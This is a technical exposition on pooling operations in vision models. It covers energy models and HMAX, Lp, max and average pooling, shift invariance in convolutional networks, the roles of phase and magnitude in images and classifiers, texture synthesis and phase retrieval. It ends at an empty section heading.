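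The model has discarded the positions of its features by the C2 layer, but it can still distinguish a picture from a finely scrambled copy, unlike the wide pools that confused T with L. Riesenhuber and Poggio tested this on a version with 256 features, each combining four neighbouring C1 units. They cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them, and the responses fell sharply as the tiles got smaller. The features overlap, so a cut that preserves one usually breaks another. With the larger feature set, the model also recognized the right paperclip in 90% of displays containing a second one, compared with 40% for the basic version, which had ten C2 units.

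Later versions of HMAX matched biology more closely. Serre and Riesenhuber (2004) gave the early layers realistic simple- and complex-cell tuning and found that the view-tuned units kept their tolerance. Serre (2006) replaced the hand-designed intermediate features with a large set learned without labels from natural images. Some of the learned units' responses to pairs of bars agreed with recordings from V4, an intermediate visual area.

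### Do complex cells take a maximum?

In 2004, Lampl and colleagues recorded the membrane voltage of complex cells in anaesthetized cats while showing the cats one or two bars. In many cells, the response to both bars together was close to the larger of the responses to each bar alone, as HMAX assumes. This seems to contradict the energy model, in which the effect of a second bar depends on its distance from the first.

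*Mechanisms Underlying Response Suppression in Cat Visual Cortex* (Finn, 2007) reports further recordings, made with David Ferster, that largely reconcile the two results. Some cells behaved like energy units and others took something close to a maximum, but most fell in between, with no sign of two separate groups. Cells that came closer to taking a maximum responded to a wider range of spatial frequencies. An energy model with one quadrature pair reproduced the cells that behaved like energy units, and adding a second pair with a different preferred frequency made the model behave more like the cells that took a maximum.

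A short calculation shows why the second pair helps. For filters of frequency k without a window, two equal bars at a distance d have 2 + 2 cos kd times the energy of one bar, which ranges from 4 down to 0. Adding an equally strong pair of frequency 2k changes the ratio to

2 + cos kd + cos 2kd.

This ratio never falls below 0.875, because distances that cause cancellation at one frequency do not cause it at the other. A true maximum would give a ratio of 1 at every distance. The sum gives a ratio close to 1 over a range of distances, but the ratio reaches 4 when the bars coincide. Responses that resemble a maximum therefore do not prove that the cortex has a circuit for computing one.

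### Pooling over the copies of a template

Poggio later worked on a general theory of such models. Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, start from the set of all transformed versions of an image I, which they call its orbit. For any shift or rotation g that preserves inner products, and any template t,

⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩.

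Moving the image one way has the same effect as moving the template the other way. A system that stores every transformed version of a template can therefore compute an invariant description of a new image from a single view.

For example, an image of four pixels in a ring, (3, 1, 0, 0), has inner products of 5, 1, 0 and 6 with the four shifted copies of the template (1, 2, 0, 0). If the image moves one step to (0, 3, 1, 0), the inner products become 6, 5, 1 and 0. These are the same values in a different order, so any pooling function that ignores order gives the same result for both images. The average is 3, the mean square is 15.5 and the maximum is 6. Anselmi and colleagues treat averaging, the energy model and the maximum as three cases of one family, in which the pool averages the nth powers of the inner products and n is 1, 2 or very large.

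Each of these numbers is invariant, but none identifies the image by itself. Any four-pixel image with the same total brightness also gives an average of 3. The full distribution of the values, which a group of complex cells could represent as a histogram, carries much more information about the image. Anselmi and colleagues prove that two images have the same distribution of transformed versions only if one is a transformed version of the other. Enough templates can then distinguish any finite set of images, and the number of templates required grows only logarithmically with the number of images. This signature is more specific than a projection norm, which is the same for every direction in the subspace.

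The theory applies exactly only if the transformations form a compact group and the pool covers all of it. In a group, each transformation can be undone, and any two in succession make another in the group. Compact means, roughly, closed and bounded. Rotation in the picture plane qualifies because a full turn returns to the start. Shifts and changes of size also form groups, but they are unbounded, so a pool covers only part of their range. Invariance then requires that the image and the template stop overlapping before the template reaches the edge of the pool. If the pool extends a distance b either way from its centre, the image b′ and the template a, the largest tolerable shift is b − b′ − a. With b = 10, b′ = 4 and a = 2, it is 4. Smaller templates therefore allow larger shifts. Tolerance to changes of size instead favours templates with a narrow range of frequencies, and Anselmi and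 colleagues argue that Gabor functions are the best compromise between the two.

Many changes that matter for recognition do not form groups of image transformations. When a head turns, for example, one side of the face disappears, and no operation on the image alone can recover it. Under the theory, invariance to such changes is only approximate and holds over limited ranges, and the templates must be objects of the same kind that change in the same way, such as other faces.

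In Anselmi and colleagues' theory, one layer can give an invariant and unique signature for a whole image that shifts as a unit. Further layers are needed to recognize the parts of a scene separately, to tolerate parts that move relative to each other, and to reuse parts across objects.

### Convolutional networks and small shifts

Convolutional networks inherited the neocognitron's shared weights and its alternation of matching and pooling, but they usually learn their templates from labelled examples. They also save computation by striding, which means keeping only some of the outputs, such as every second one. This makes the result depend on where the pattern falls relative to the positions kept.

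Taking the maximum of each non-overlapping pair in a row of filter outputs, (0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0), gives (5, 5, 0). If the pattern moves one step to the right, the row becomes (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0) and the result is (0, 5, 0). The total drops from 10 to 5, although the pattern has only moved. This is aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart misrepresent rapid variation.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) cites earlier findings that small shifts can drastically change a network's output, and proposes a remedy from signal processing. The network computes the maximum at every position, blurs the results and only then discards some of them. If each blurred value in the example is half the value at its own position plus a quarter of each neighbouring value, the total is 7.5 both before and after the shift, but the individual values still differ, and their maximum changes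 from 3.75 to 5.

Blurring seems to make some networks more invariant to shifts, but not all. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) compares a network's responses to original images and to copies shifted by up to 10 pixels. On handwritten digits, blurring made the responses more similar with or without striding. On small colour photographs, it made them much less similar in the network without striding.

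When a network uses striding, blurring reduces aliasing but does not remove it. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) replaces blurring with a form of downsampling that provably preserves shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) traces another part of the problem to the nonlinear steps between the filters. For instance, squaring a wave produces one of twice the frequency, which the existing samples may be too sparse to represent. A sharp threshold produces arbitrarily high frequencies, but a polynomial multiplies the highest frequency by at most its degree, so *Alias-Free Convnets* uses polynomials. It aims for invariance even to shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

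Chaman and Dokmanić had used a different approach in 2020, building networks whose outputs are exactly invariant to circular shifts by whole pixels, although their internal signals still contain aliasing. In a circular shift, pixels that leave one edge of the image return at the opposite edge. A moving camera instead brings new scenery into view, so the outputs of these networks may still change.

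## What do L2, Lp and max pooling each keep?

The energy model pools filter outputs by taking the length of the vector they form, while HMAX takes their maximum. Both rules are Lp norms. The L2 norm gives the length of the projection onto the subspace, whichever axes one chooses within it. Every other Lp norm depends on the axes, so it is meaningful only if the individual filters are meaningful.

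### Dependence on the axes

For filter outputs a₁, …, a_b and an exponent p of at least 1, the Lp norm is

‖a‖_p = (|a₁|^p + … + |a_b|^p)^(1/p).

With p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute outputs, and with p = 2 it is their length. As p grows, the largest output dominates the sum, and the norm approaches the maximum absolute output. For outputs of 3 and 4, the norm is 7 at p = 1, 5 at p = 2 and 4.02 at p = 10, and it tends to 4. (Some versions divide the sum by the number of outputs, so that p = 1 gives an average. In pools of equal size this only changes the scale.)

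| Outputs | L1 | L2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (5, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (3.54, 3.54) | 7.07 | 5 | 3.54 |

All three rows can describe the same input, measured along different perpendicular axes in the same plane, but only the L2 column stays constant. The norm for any exponent p other than 2 can change when the axes rotate. If the outputs are (1, 0) and we rotate the axes by 45°, both outputs have a size of 0.71 and the norm goes from 1 to 2^(1/p − 1/2), which equals 1 only at p = 2.

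In a b-dimensional subspace, the Lp norm of a projection with fixed Euclidean length can vary by a factor of up to b^|1/p − 1/2|. For L1 or max pooling in four dimensions, this factor is two. Independent subspace analysis with an L2 norm finds subspaces without preferred axes, so a maximum over the basis it returns would be partly arbitrary.

For a quadrature pair and a sliding grating of amplitude A, the L1 norm varies between A and 1.41A, and the maximum between 0.71A and A. With four filters at phases 45° apart, the maximum stays between 0.92A and A. The maximum over every unit-length filter in the plane is exactly the projection norm, because one of those filters points along the projection. A maximum can therefore be almost phase invariant too, but it needs more filters than a sum of squares.

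In practice, L2 pools rarely use perpendicular filters with equal weights, so their invariance is approximate. In *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and colleagues learned filters with overlapping pools on a grid, as in topographic ICA, but gave more weight to the middle of each pool. A small shift of the image that lowers one filter's output tends to raise that of a similar neighbour. Their pooled descriptors of photographic patches changed less under shifts, with or without a 25° rotation, than descriptors from the same method without pooling.

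### Sparse, dense and noisy responses

The outputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have an L2 norm of 4. Their L1 norms are 4 and 8, and their maximums are 4 and 2. So for a given L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the response is spread over many filters, and the maximum is larger when the response is concentrated in one.

The choice of norm affects how well a weak background hides a strong response. If 100 filters each have a background output of 0.5 and a pattern raises one of them to 5, the L1 norm rises from 50 to 54.5, the L2 norm from 5 to 7.05, and the maximum from 0.5 to 5.

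Max pooling has the opposite weakness: it does poorly when the evidence is spread thinly over many outputs. If a pattern slightly raises all 100 outputs and each has independent noise, a sum or average largely evens out the noise, but the maximum depends on a single output. One faulty filter can also determine the maximum. Even with no pattern present, the maximum over a pool of N outputs with independent Gaussian noise grows roughly in proportion to √(log N).

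### How well do average and max pooling separate classes?

Around 2009, object recognition systems such as the one in *Linear spatial pyramid matching using sparse coding* began to use max pooling instead of average pooling, and accuracy improved. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, used a simple model to look for the reason. In the model, a feature is present at each of P locations independently, with probability α₁ in images of one class and α₂ in images of the other.

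The average over the pool has mean α and variance α(1 − α)/P. Enlarging the pool reduces the variance without changing the gap between the two classes' means, so a larger pool always separates the classes better. The maximum is 1 if the feature occurs anywhere in the pool, which has probability 1 − (1 − α)^P. In a very small pool, the maximum is rarely 1 for either class if the feature is rare. In a very large pool, it is nearly always 1 for both, so the gap between the classes' means is widest at some size in between.

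The table applies these formulas to three pairs of frequencies that Boureau and colleagues plotted. Separation is the gap between the class means divided by the sum of the two standard deviations, measured at the pool size where max pooling gives the widest gap.

| Frequency in the two classes | Pool size | Separation, maximum | Separation, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 3 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
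| 1% and 0.5% | 138 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 1% and 0.01% | 463 | 3.10 | 1.95 |

The maximum does better only in the last row, where the feature is rare in both classes but a hundred times more common in one. A pool of 463 locations contains the feature 99% of the time in one class and less than 5% in the other.

Boureau and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, because nearby image features are strongly correlated. They tested the model's predictions on two standard image collections, one with 101 categories of objects and the other with 15 categories of scenes. They assigned the local pattern at each location to one of 256 "codewords", pooled each codeword's occurrences over the image and trained a linear classifier on the results. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

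| Pooling | Objects, P = 1,024 | Objects, P = 256 | Scenes, P = 1,024 | Scenes, P = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 32.4 | 28.6 | 69.8 | 66.3 |
| Maximum | 31.7 | 30.4 | 63.5 | 64.3 |
| Expected maximum | 37.9 | 42.0 | 67.2 | 72.6 |

As predicted, average pooling did best with the largest pool, while max pooling peaked at an intermediate size of 512, with 32.7% for objects and 64.8% for scenes. The best pool size grew with the number of codewords, as each codeword became rarer. The last row shows a third rule, which takes the average ᾱ over all locations and computes 1 − (1 − ᾱ)^P, the expected maximum of P independent samples. With a well-chosen P, this rule did better than both average and max pooling in every case tested.

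For features that are only present or absent, every normalized Lp norm with a finite exponent is ᾱ^(1/p), which can be converted back into the average. The maximum keeps less, since it records only whether the count is zero, so it does not win by keeping more information. The curved functions give a linear classifier a better scale, because they stretch the differences between rare features. In *Learning Hierarchical Feature Extractors For Image Recognition*, Boureau (2012) reports that the advantage of max pooling shrank considerably with a nonlinear classifier, which fits this explanation.

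For graded outputs that follow an exponential distribution, the model instead predicts that the maximum always benefits from a larger pool, and the experimental results matched this prediction. Max pooling also beat average pooling on the object images, which the simple model does not predict. Boureau suggests that clutter may be responsible. In simulated pools of 500 outputs, the averages for two classes began to overlap when the amount of clutter varied from image to image, but the maxima stayed well apart.

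### Fitting the exponent to photographs

These experiments evaluate pooling by how well a classifier performs with it. One can also learn the pooling rule from the statistics of images, as Kayser, Körding and König did in *Learning the Nonlinearity of Neurons from Natural Visual Stimuli* (2003). In 2007, Aapo Hyvärinen and Urs Köster applied this approach to independent subspace analysis by replacing the L2 norm in each group with an Lp norm and comparing the likelihood of natural image patches under different exponents and group sizes.

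The exponent in such a model describes the shape of the joint distribution of filter outputs. If two outputs are independent and each has a density proportional to exp(−|s|), their joint density is proportional to exp(−(|s₁| + |s₂|)), which depends only on the L1 norm. Its contours are diamonds with their corners on the axes, so the axes differ from other directions. If the outputs are instead Gaussian and share a varying contrast, the exponent is 2 and the contours are circles, so all directions are equivalent.

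Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge (2009), in *Hierarchical Modeling of Local Image Features through Lp-Nested Symmetric Distributions*, report that the best exponent in the 2007 study was close to 2, which supports the L2 norm that independent subspace analysis had assumed. Köster (2009), in *A Probabilistic Approach to the Primary Visual Cortex*, reports that the best group size was always larger than one but depended strongly on the patch size and image preparation. Small groups fitted best only after contrast normalization; without it, very large groups did, and in some cases a single group containing every filter. Köster's explanation is that shared contrast otherwise swamps the more specific dependencies between filters.

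Later work further weakened the case for small groups. In *The Conjoint Effect of Divisive Normalization and Orientation Selectivity on Redundancy Reduction*, Sinz and Bethge fitted one Lp norm to whole patches and found best exponents from about 1.2 to 2, depending on the filters. At exactly 2, all their sets of filters fitted equally well, because rotating the axes does not change the L2 norm. Sinz and colleagues then showed that the exponent is about 2 for neighbouring filters and falls as the filters move apart. They expect it to reach about 0.8 for filters so distant that their outputs are independent.

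Sinz and colleagues also tested independent subspace analysis on 8-by-8-pixel patches. Without contrast normalization, dividing the filters into more groups worsened the fit, raising the average loss per component from 1.40 with two groups to 1.55 with sixteen. With sixteen groups, their measure of dependence was 0.63 between the norms of different groups but only 0.24 between filters in the same group, the reverse of what the model assumes. After normalization, almost no dependence remained, and models with and without groups fitted about equally well. They concluded that pooling like that in complex cells can reduce redundancy only in larger patches.

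An exponent of 2 therefore shows that a group has no preferred axes, but not that its directions differ in phase, because shared contrast alone can produce the same circular contours.

### Learned norms in neural networks

Gulcehre, Cho and colleagues (2013), in *Learned-Norm Pooling for Deep Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks*, let each unit of a network learn its own exponent. A unit with N filter outputs computes

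( (1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ − cᵢ|^p )^(1/p),

and training adjusts the filters, the centres cᵢ and the exponent p, which stays above 1. The points where a unit's value is constant form a rounded or box-like shape, depending on p. On an artificial problem with a curved boundary between two classes, three such units always separated the training data perfectly. With only two units, at least one of ten attempts succeeded, while none did when the exponent was fixed at 2.

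The exponents started near 3 and moved to different values on different datasets, averaging 3.44 for handwritten digits, 2.04 for faces and 5.81 for Pentomino, a benchmark known to be hard to optimize. Gulcehre and colleagues conclude that no single exponent is best for every dataset. But another five networks trained on the same digits averaged 2.16, so the exponent depends on more than the data.

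The gains in accuracy were also uneven. On Pentomino, the error fell to about 32%, from an earlier best of 44.6%. On digits, the network reached 99.03% accuracy, no better than the 99.06% of maxout units, which take the maximum of their filter outputs. On faces, learning the exponent gave an error of 20.75%, compared with 21% when the exponent was fixed at 2.

A learned exponent is hard to interpret because the filters can compensate for it. For any two outputs a and b,

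|a| + |b| = max(|a + b|, |a − b|).

A two-filter unit with an exponent of 1 can therefore compute the same functions as one that takes the maximum absolute output, using the sum and difference of the original filters. Although their exponents are at opposite ends of the range, the two units differ only in their choice of axes.

Generalized-mean pooling, used for image retrieval, still has an adjustable exponent p and applies the normalized formula to positive inputs. As p falls towards zero, the formula approaches the geometric mean. Wu, Wen and Zhang (2026), in *Geometric Mean Pooling for Equal-Weight Multiplicative Coarse-Graining*, combine the geometric mean of the outputs' sizes with the product of their signs. In a test of whether the product of a list of independent random numbers was negative, their rule was always right, while average and max pooling did little better than guessing.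 On photographs and molecules, the benefit depended on the rest of the network, and they recommend the rule only where multiplication is a plausible way to combine the outputs. The rule's result depends heavily on the choice of axes. The vector (3, 4) gives 3.46, but the same vector on rotated axes, (5, 0), gives essentially zero.

### Choosing a rule

The L2 norm suits a group of filters when the input can vary by something like a rotation, which gradually shifts the response from one filter to another. The standard example is a change in phase.

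Max pooling suits a group of alternatives when the next stage depends only on whether one of them is present. For example, if copies of a template are placed at well-separated positions, a strong match at one position should count fully even if the others don't respond. An average is safer when the evidence is many weak, noisy responses.

A plot of the filters' joint outputs can help show which case applies. Points crowded along the axes suggest separate features, while a round cloud gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another. Shared contrast can also make the cloud round, so one still has to check whether moving around the cloud produces a recognizable change in the input.

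## How much of a signal's structure lies in its phase?

Most of what people recognize in a photograph depends on the phases of waves that span the whole picture. Energy models discard phase only inside small windows, where magnitudes matter more. How much structure pooling loses therefore depends on the size of the window and on whether later stages preserve information about where each energy came from.

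### Swapping phases between two images

The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of gratings that each cover the whole picture. Each grating has a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude is again the norm of the image's projection onto a plane (up to scale), and the phase is the projection's angle in that plane.

In *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, Oppenheim and Lim (1981) combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another, and the result looked like the photograph that supplied the phases. When they kept a picture's phases and set every magnitude to 1, many of its features were still easy to identify. The result looked more natural when they used magnitudes averaged over five unrelated pictures instead. Keeping the correct magnitudes and setting every phase to zero did not preserve the picture.

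A recorded spoken sentence also stayed intelligible with only its phases, but not with only its magnitudes. Crystallographers had noticed the effect earlier. In 1961 Srinivasan combined the phases of one crystal structure with the magnitudes of another, and the peaks in the resulting map lay close to the atoms of the structure that supplied the phases.

Phases can even determine a signal completely, apart from its overall scale. Oppenheim and Lim give theorems showing this for signals of finite length, essentially as long as the signal is not a shorter one passed through a symmetric filter. They also used an iterative method to reconstruct a 128 by 128 pixel image from its phases.

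### Why the phases usually win

Shifting a signal changes its Fourier phases but not its Fourier magnitudes, so information about position must be in the phases.

| Signal | Values |
|---|---|
| Spike | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Bump | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 1, 0 |
| Phases of the spike, magnitudes of the bump | 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Phases of the bump, magnitudes of the spike | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 |

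The phases determine a feature's position, and the magnitudes determine its width. The many lines and edges in a photograph occur where waves of many frequencies line up. If 100 waves of amplitude 1 all peak at one point, they add up to 100 there. With random phases, their sum is typically about 7 in size. Scrambling the phases therefore destroys edges even though every wave keeps its amplitude.

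Photographs also have similar magnitudes, which usually fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*). Swapping magnitudes between two photographs therefore replaces each set with a similar one.

Suppose one image has magnitudes aₖ and phases φₖ, another has magnitudes bₖ and phases ψₖ, and a hybrid combines the first image's magnitudes with the second's phases. Up to a constant, the inner product of the hybrid with the second image is Σ aₖbₖ, which is never negative. Its inner product with the first image is Σ aₖ² cos(φₖ − ψₖ), whose terms largely cancel. The cosine between the hybrid and the second image equals the cosine between the two lists of magnitudes, as Yıldırım (2026) points out in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*.

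That cosine is above 0.99 for the lists (4, 2, 1) and (5, 2, 1), but only 0.26 for (4, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 4, 0.5). The second pair resembles two striped textures with different spacings. The software demonstration *Amplitude swapping* notes that magnitudes can matter more than phases for textures whose spectra are concentrated at a few frequencies.

Oppenheim and Lim give other exceptions, such as a steadily held vowel. Listeners recognize it by its resonances, which show up in the magnitudes, so a phase-only version probably would not preserve it. They propose that phases are enough when the magnitudes vary smoothly with frequency. Setting the magnitudes to 1 then mainly strengthens the high frequencies, which sharpens edges without moving them.

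### Do image classifiers depend on phase?

Convolutional networks seem to rely on magnitudes more than people do. *Adversarial amplitude swap towards robust image classifiers* (2022) describes an earlier test on a hybrid image, which combined the phases of a revolver image with the magnitudes of a jigsaw puzzle image, and concludes that the magnitudes generally determine a convolutional network's prediction. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) trains networks on such hybrids, giving each one the label of the image that supplied its phases, which encourages the network to use the phases.

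Ricci and colleagues found that a network can learn to use magnitudes first and phases later. They trained a small network to tell patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. Early in training, it did about equally well on both sets, so it was relying on magnitudes. Later, its performance on the swapped patches fell relative to its performance on the ordinary ones.

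They also analysed an artificial task in which the two classes have the same magnitudes and pairwise correlations, and differ only in how the phase of one frequency is distributed. An energy unit tuned to that frequency can't distinguish the classes, because its output has the same distribution in both. If all frequencies are equally strong on average, a single artificial neuron trained on one new example at a time needs on the order of N³ examples for N pixels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

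Real images are easier to learn. When Ricci and colleagues set all the magnitudes in the cotton and lace patches to 1, learning started much later. When they instead gave both classes the magnitudes of one class, learning was faster, even though these magnitudes could not distinguish the classes. They propose that the strong low frequencies direct the network towards a small subspace that also contains the useful phases. The calculation suggests that the number of examples needed then grows almost in proportion to N, but part of this argument is still a conjecture.

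Yıldırım performed the swap inside trained networks, using 2,488 pairs of images from different classes. At a chosen layer, each activation took its size from one image and its phase from the other. An ordinary activation is a single real number, so its only "phase" is its sign. The table shows how often the network predicted the class of the image that supplied the phase or sign, after a swap in the last block of layers.

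| Network | What was swapped | Followed the donor |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | Sign | 91% |
| ResNet-50, a convolutional network | Sign, before negative values become zero | 88% |
| PRISM2D, with complex-valued activations | Angle | 76% |
| GFNet, which filters in the Fourier domain | Sign | 75% |

PRISM2D and GFNet classify about 78% of unaltered images correctly. Swapping in another image's phases at the pixel level changed the prediction to that image's class only about 14% of the time. In the ResNet, swapping signs after the step that removes negative values had no effect, because no negative values remained. Replacing the magnitudes at that point with an average over many images reduced accuracy almost to chance.

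Only PRISM2D's activations match the subspace features of energy models. Each activation is a pair of numbers with a length and an angle. Replacing the lengths with averages left accuracy near 78%, while randomizing the angles reduced it to about 2%, against 1% for guessing. But PRISM2D is designed to preserve phase from layer to layer, and random angles produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that this network uses the angles, but not how well a network trained on the lengths alone would do.

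The results for signs partly follow from geometry. If the activations of two images are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, a hybrid has an expected cosine of 2/π, or 0.64, with the sign donor and zero with the magnitude donor. A final layer that computes weighted sums will therefore tend to follow the signs even if the network has learned no special code for them. (This argument is weaker for swaps in early layers, which many nonlinear steps follow.)

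### Phase inside a small window

A Fourier phase describes a wave across the whole image, while the phase that an energy unit discards describes a short stretch of wave inside its window. For example, the Fourier magnitudes of a single bright dot are the same wherever the dot lies, so its position can't be recovered from them. But energy units near the dot respond most strongly, so the responses of units across the image are enough to locate it to within about the width of a window.

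Similarly, Oppenheim and Lim note that phase matters relatively little within short segments of speech, although the phases of a whole sentence are enough to make it intelligible.

Morgan, Ross and Hayes (1991), in *The relative importance of local phase and local amplitude*, divided natural images into patches, computed a Fourier transform for each patch, and combined the magnitudes from one image with the phases from the corresponding patches of another. The result looked like the image that supplied the phases when the patches were large, but like the image that supplied the magnitudes when they were small enough.

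Magnitude must dominate when a patch is a single pixel. Such a patch has only one Fourier coefficient, its brightness, and since brightness is never negative, the magnitude fully determines it. But Morgan and colleagues found that the average brightness of each patch did not alone explain the dominance of magnitudes. They attribute it to the positions of the patches, which already provide the information that global phases would otherwise supply. What remains within each patch is mostly texture, which depends more on magnitude. Blurring the images before the swap strengthened the effect.

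### Phase congruency

Local phase still distinguishes a line from an edge, as in the earlier example of two patterns with the same energy. Morrone and Owens based a general definition of visual features on this fact in *Feature detection from local energy* (1987). They place features where the phases of an image's component waves agree most closely, and the phase at which the waves agree determines the type of feature.

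Kovesi (1999), in *Image Features from Phase Congruency*, gives the measure of agreement in the form

PC = max over φ of Σ Aₙ cos(φₙ − φ) / Σ Aₙ,

where Aₙ and φₙ are the amplitude and local phase of the nth wave. If each wave is an arrow of length Aₙ pointing in the direction φₙ, the measure is the length of the arrows' sum divided by their total length. It is 1 if all the arrows point the same way.

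A square wave, for example, is the sum of sin x, (1/3) sin 3x, (1/5) sin 5x and so on. At each step all these waves are in phase, so the measure is 1. In the middle of a flat stretch, the measure is 0.57 for the first three waves, and adding more lowers it further. Kovesi shows that shifting the phase of every wave in this series by the same amount, from 0° up to 90°, gradually turns the steps into lines without changing the magnitudes.

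The energy of a broad quadrature pair that covers all the frequencies is the squared length of the arrows' sum. Such a pair adds the waves before squaring, while a set of narrow pairs squares each wave separately. The table compares the broad pair with the narrow pairs for a pattern with two frequencies.

| Projections at the two frequencies | Separate energies, added | Energy of the sum | Phase congruency |
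|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) and (3, 4) | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| (3, 4) and (4, −3) | 50 | 50 | 0.71 |
| (3, 4) and (−3, −4) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A broad energy unit discards the phase that all its waves share, but still responds to how well those waves line up. This may help explain why Felsen and colleagues found complex cells sensitive to the natural phases of images. Narrow units also discard the alignment between frequencies.

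In *Feature detection in human vision*, Morrone and Burr (1988) used local energy to model the features people see. A peak in energy marks a feature, which is a line if the peak comes mainly from even filters and an edge if it comes mainly from odd filters. If both kinds respond, people see both features, either together or in alternation. Energy is therefore enough to locate a feature, but identifying it requires the separate filter outputs. The model predicted the positions of perceived features well in a series of test images.

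Kovesi prefers phase congruency to energy for finding features because it does not change with contrast, so one threshold can work for many images. But it is sensitive to noise, because tiny random fluctuations in an almost uniform region can line up and look significant. Kovesi therefore estimates the noise and compensates for it. The measure is also only meaningful when many frequencies are present, because a single wave has a congruency of 1 whatever its phase.

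### Pooling energies into a texture

Averaging local energies over a whole image removes the information about position that the separate units provided. If a quadrature pair visits every position and the image wraps around at its edges, its average energy is proportional to

Σₖ |Wₖ|² |Fₖ|²,

where Fₖ are the Fourier coefficients of the image and Wₖ those of the filter pair. Only the magnitudes of the image appear. A photograph and a copy with scrambled phases therefore have exactly the same average energies, although only the photograph is recognizable.

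Multiplying two filters' energies at each position before averaging preserves more information than averaging each filter's energies separately. Suppose both filters have energies of (8, 0, 0, 0) at four positions. Each averages 2, and their product averages 16. If the second filter's energies are instead (0, 8, 0, 0), its average is still 2, but the average product is zero. Each product combines brightness values four at a time. Ricci and colleagues note that, in images whose statistics are the same at every position, correlations among more than two pixels depend on the phases. The products of local energies therefore contain some of the information in the global phases.

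The texture model that Portilla and Simoncelli published in 2000 uses such products. As Vacher and Briand (2021) explain in *The Portilla-Simoncelli Texture Model*, the model passes a sample texture through quadrature pairs, by default at four scales and four orientations, and computes statistics of their outputs. It then repeatedly adjusts an image of random noise until the image's statistics match those of the sample.

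The statistics include the average, contrast and higher moments of pixel brightness, and correlations between nearby filter outputs. According to *Sensitivity to naturalistic texture relies primarily on high spatial frequencies*, the model multiplies both the filters' signed outputs and their energies across orientations and scales, then averages the products. The model needs about 1,000 numbers, compared with 50,000 for most methods based on convolutional networks, yet Vacher and Briand report that its textures often look the same as the originals unless one looks closely.

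Portilla and Simoncelli also included relative phase. When a picture shifts, the phase φ₂ of a fine wave changes twice as much as the phase φ₁ of a coarse wave with half its frequency, so the difference φ₂ − 2φ₁ stays the same. The model captures this difference by doubling the phase of each coarse output before correlating it with the finer one. Both waves have a phase of 0° at a light line, 90° at an edge, 180° at a dark line and 270° at the reversed edge, so the difference is 0°, 270°, 180° and 90° respectively. Like energy, the difference is insensitive to small shifts, but unlike energy, it distinguishes all four patterns.

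A synthesis that doesn't match relative phase can lose the direction of shading. For example, a sawtooth pattern that brightens gradually and darkens abruptly and the negative of that pattern have the same energies at every position, the same distribution of brightness and the same correlations between pairs of pixels. A synthesis that matches only these statistics could therefore mix the two patterns, as if light fell on the ridges from both sides. Matching relative phase prevents this, because the relative phases of the two patterns differ by 180°.

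Even the full set of statistics describes textures much better than scenes. *Textures vs Non-Textures* compared how often observers called an image a texture with how often they found the model's synthetic version similar to the original, and the two rates correlated at 0.92. Averages over a whole image cannot specify where each object is. To represent a scene, a model has to keep a map of its local energies. With enough overlapping windows, this map may also constrain the phases that each energy leaves out.

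## When can a signal be recovered from the norms of its projections?

The norms of a signal's projections determine the signal, apart from its overall sign, if there are enough subspaces and they lie at suitable angles to each other. If the subspaces are all perpendicular to each other, the norms never determine the signal. In a map of local energies, the windows overlap, so several energies together can determine the phases that each one discards.

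### Phase retrieval and norm retrieval

A set of vectors w₁, …, w_K in an N-dimensional real space does phase retrieval if, for any two signals x and y, having |⟨x, wᵢ⟩| = |⟨y, wᵢ⟩| for every i implies that y = x or y = −x. The sign can't be recovered, because x and −x always give the same absolute values. The set does norm retrieval if equal absolute values guarantee at least that x and y have the same length. The definitions for subspaces replace the absolute values with the projection norms ‖Pᵢx‖.

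An orthonormal basis does norm retrieval, since the squares of the coordinates add up to the squared length, but it does not do phase retrieval. In the plane, coordinates of size 3 and 4 fit both (3, 4) and (3, −4). Adding a third vector, (1, 1), distinguishes the two, because its inner product with (3, 4) is 7 and with (3, −4) is −1.

Balan, Casazza and Edidin (2006), in *On signal reconstruction without noisy phase*, found the exact condition for recovery when each projection is onto a single vector. The condition, now called the complement property, is that whenever the vectors are split into two groups, at least one group spans the whole space.

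To see why this is enough, suppose that x and y give the same absolute values. Each wᵢ is then perpendicular to x − y (if the two inner products are equal) or to x + y (if they have opposite signs). This sorts the vectors into two groups, and one of the groups spans the space. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to a spanning set, so x = y or x = −y.

Conversely, suppose that neither group spans the space. Then some nonzero u is perpendicular to the first group and some nonzero v to the second. The inner products of u + v and u − v with every vector have the same absolute values, but the two signals are not equal up to sign.

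The minimum number of vectors is 2N − 1, which is 3 in the plane and 1,535 in 768 dimensions. If there are only 2N − 2 vectors, they can be split into two groups of N − 1, and neither group is large enough to span N dimensions. With 2N − 1 vectors, one group always has at least N members. That group spans the space if every set of N vectors is linearly independent, which is true of random vectors with probability 1.

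This minimum guarantees that every signal can be recovered. Balan and colleagues also show that N + 1 vectors in general position determine most signals, in the sense that no ball of signals, however small, consists entirely of exceptions.

### From vectors to subspaces

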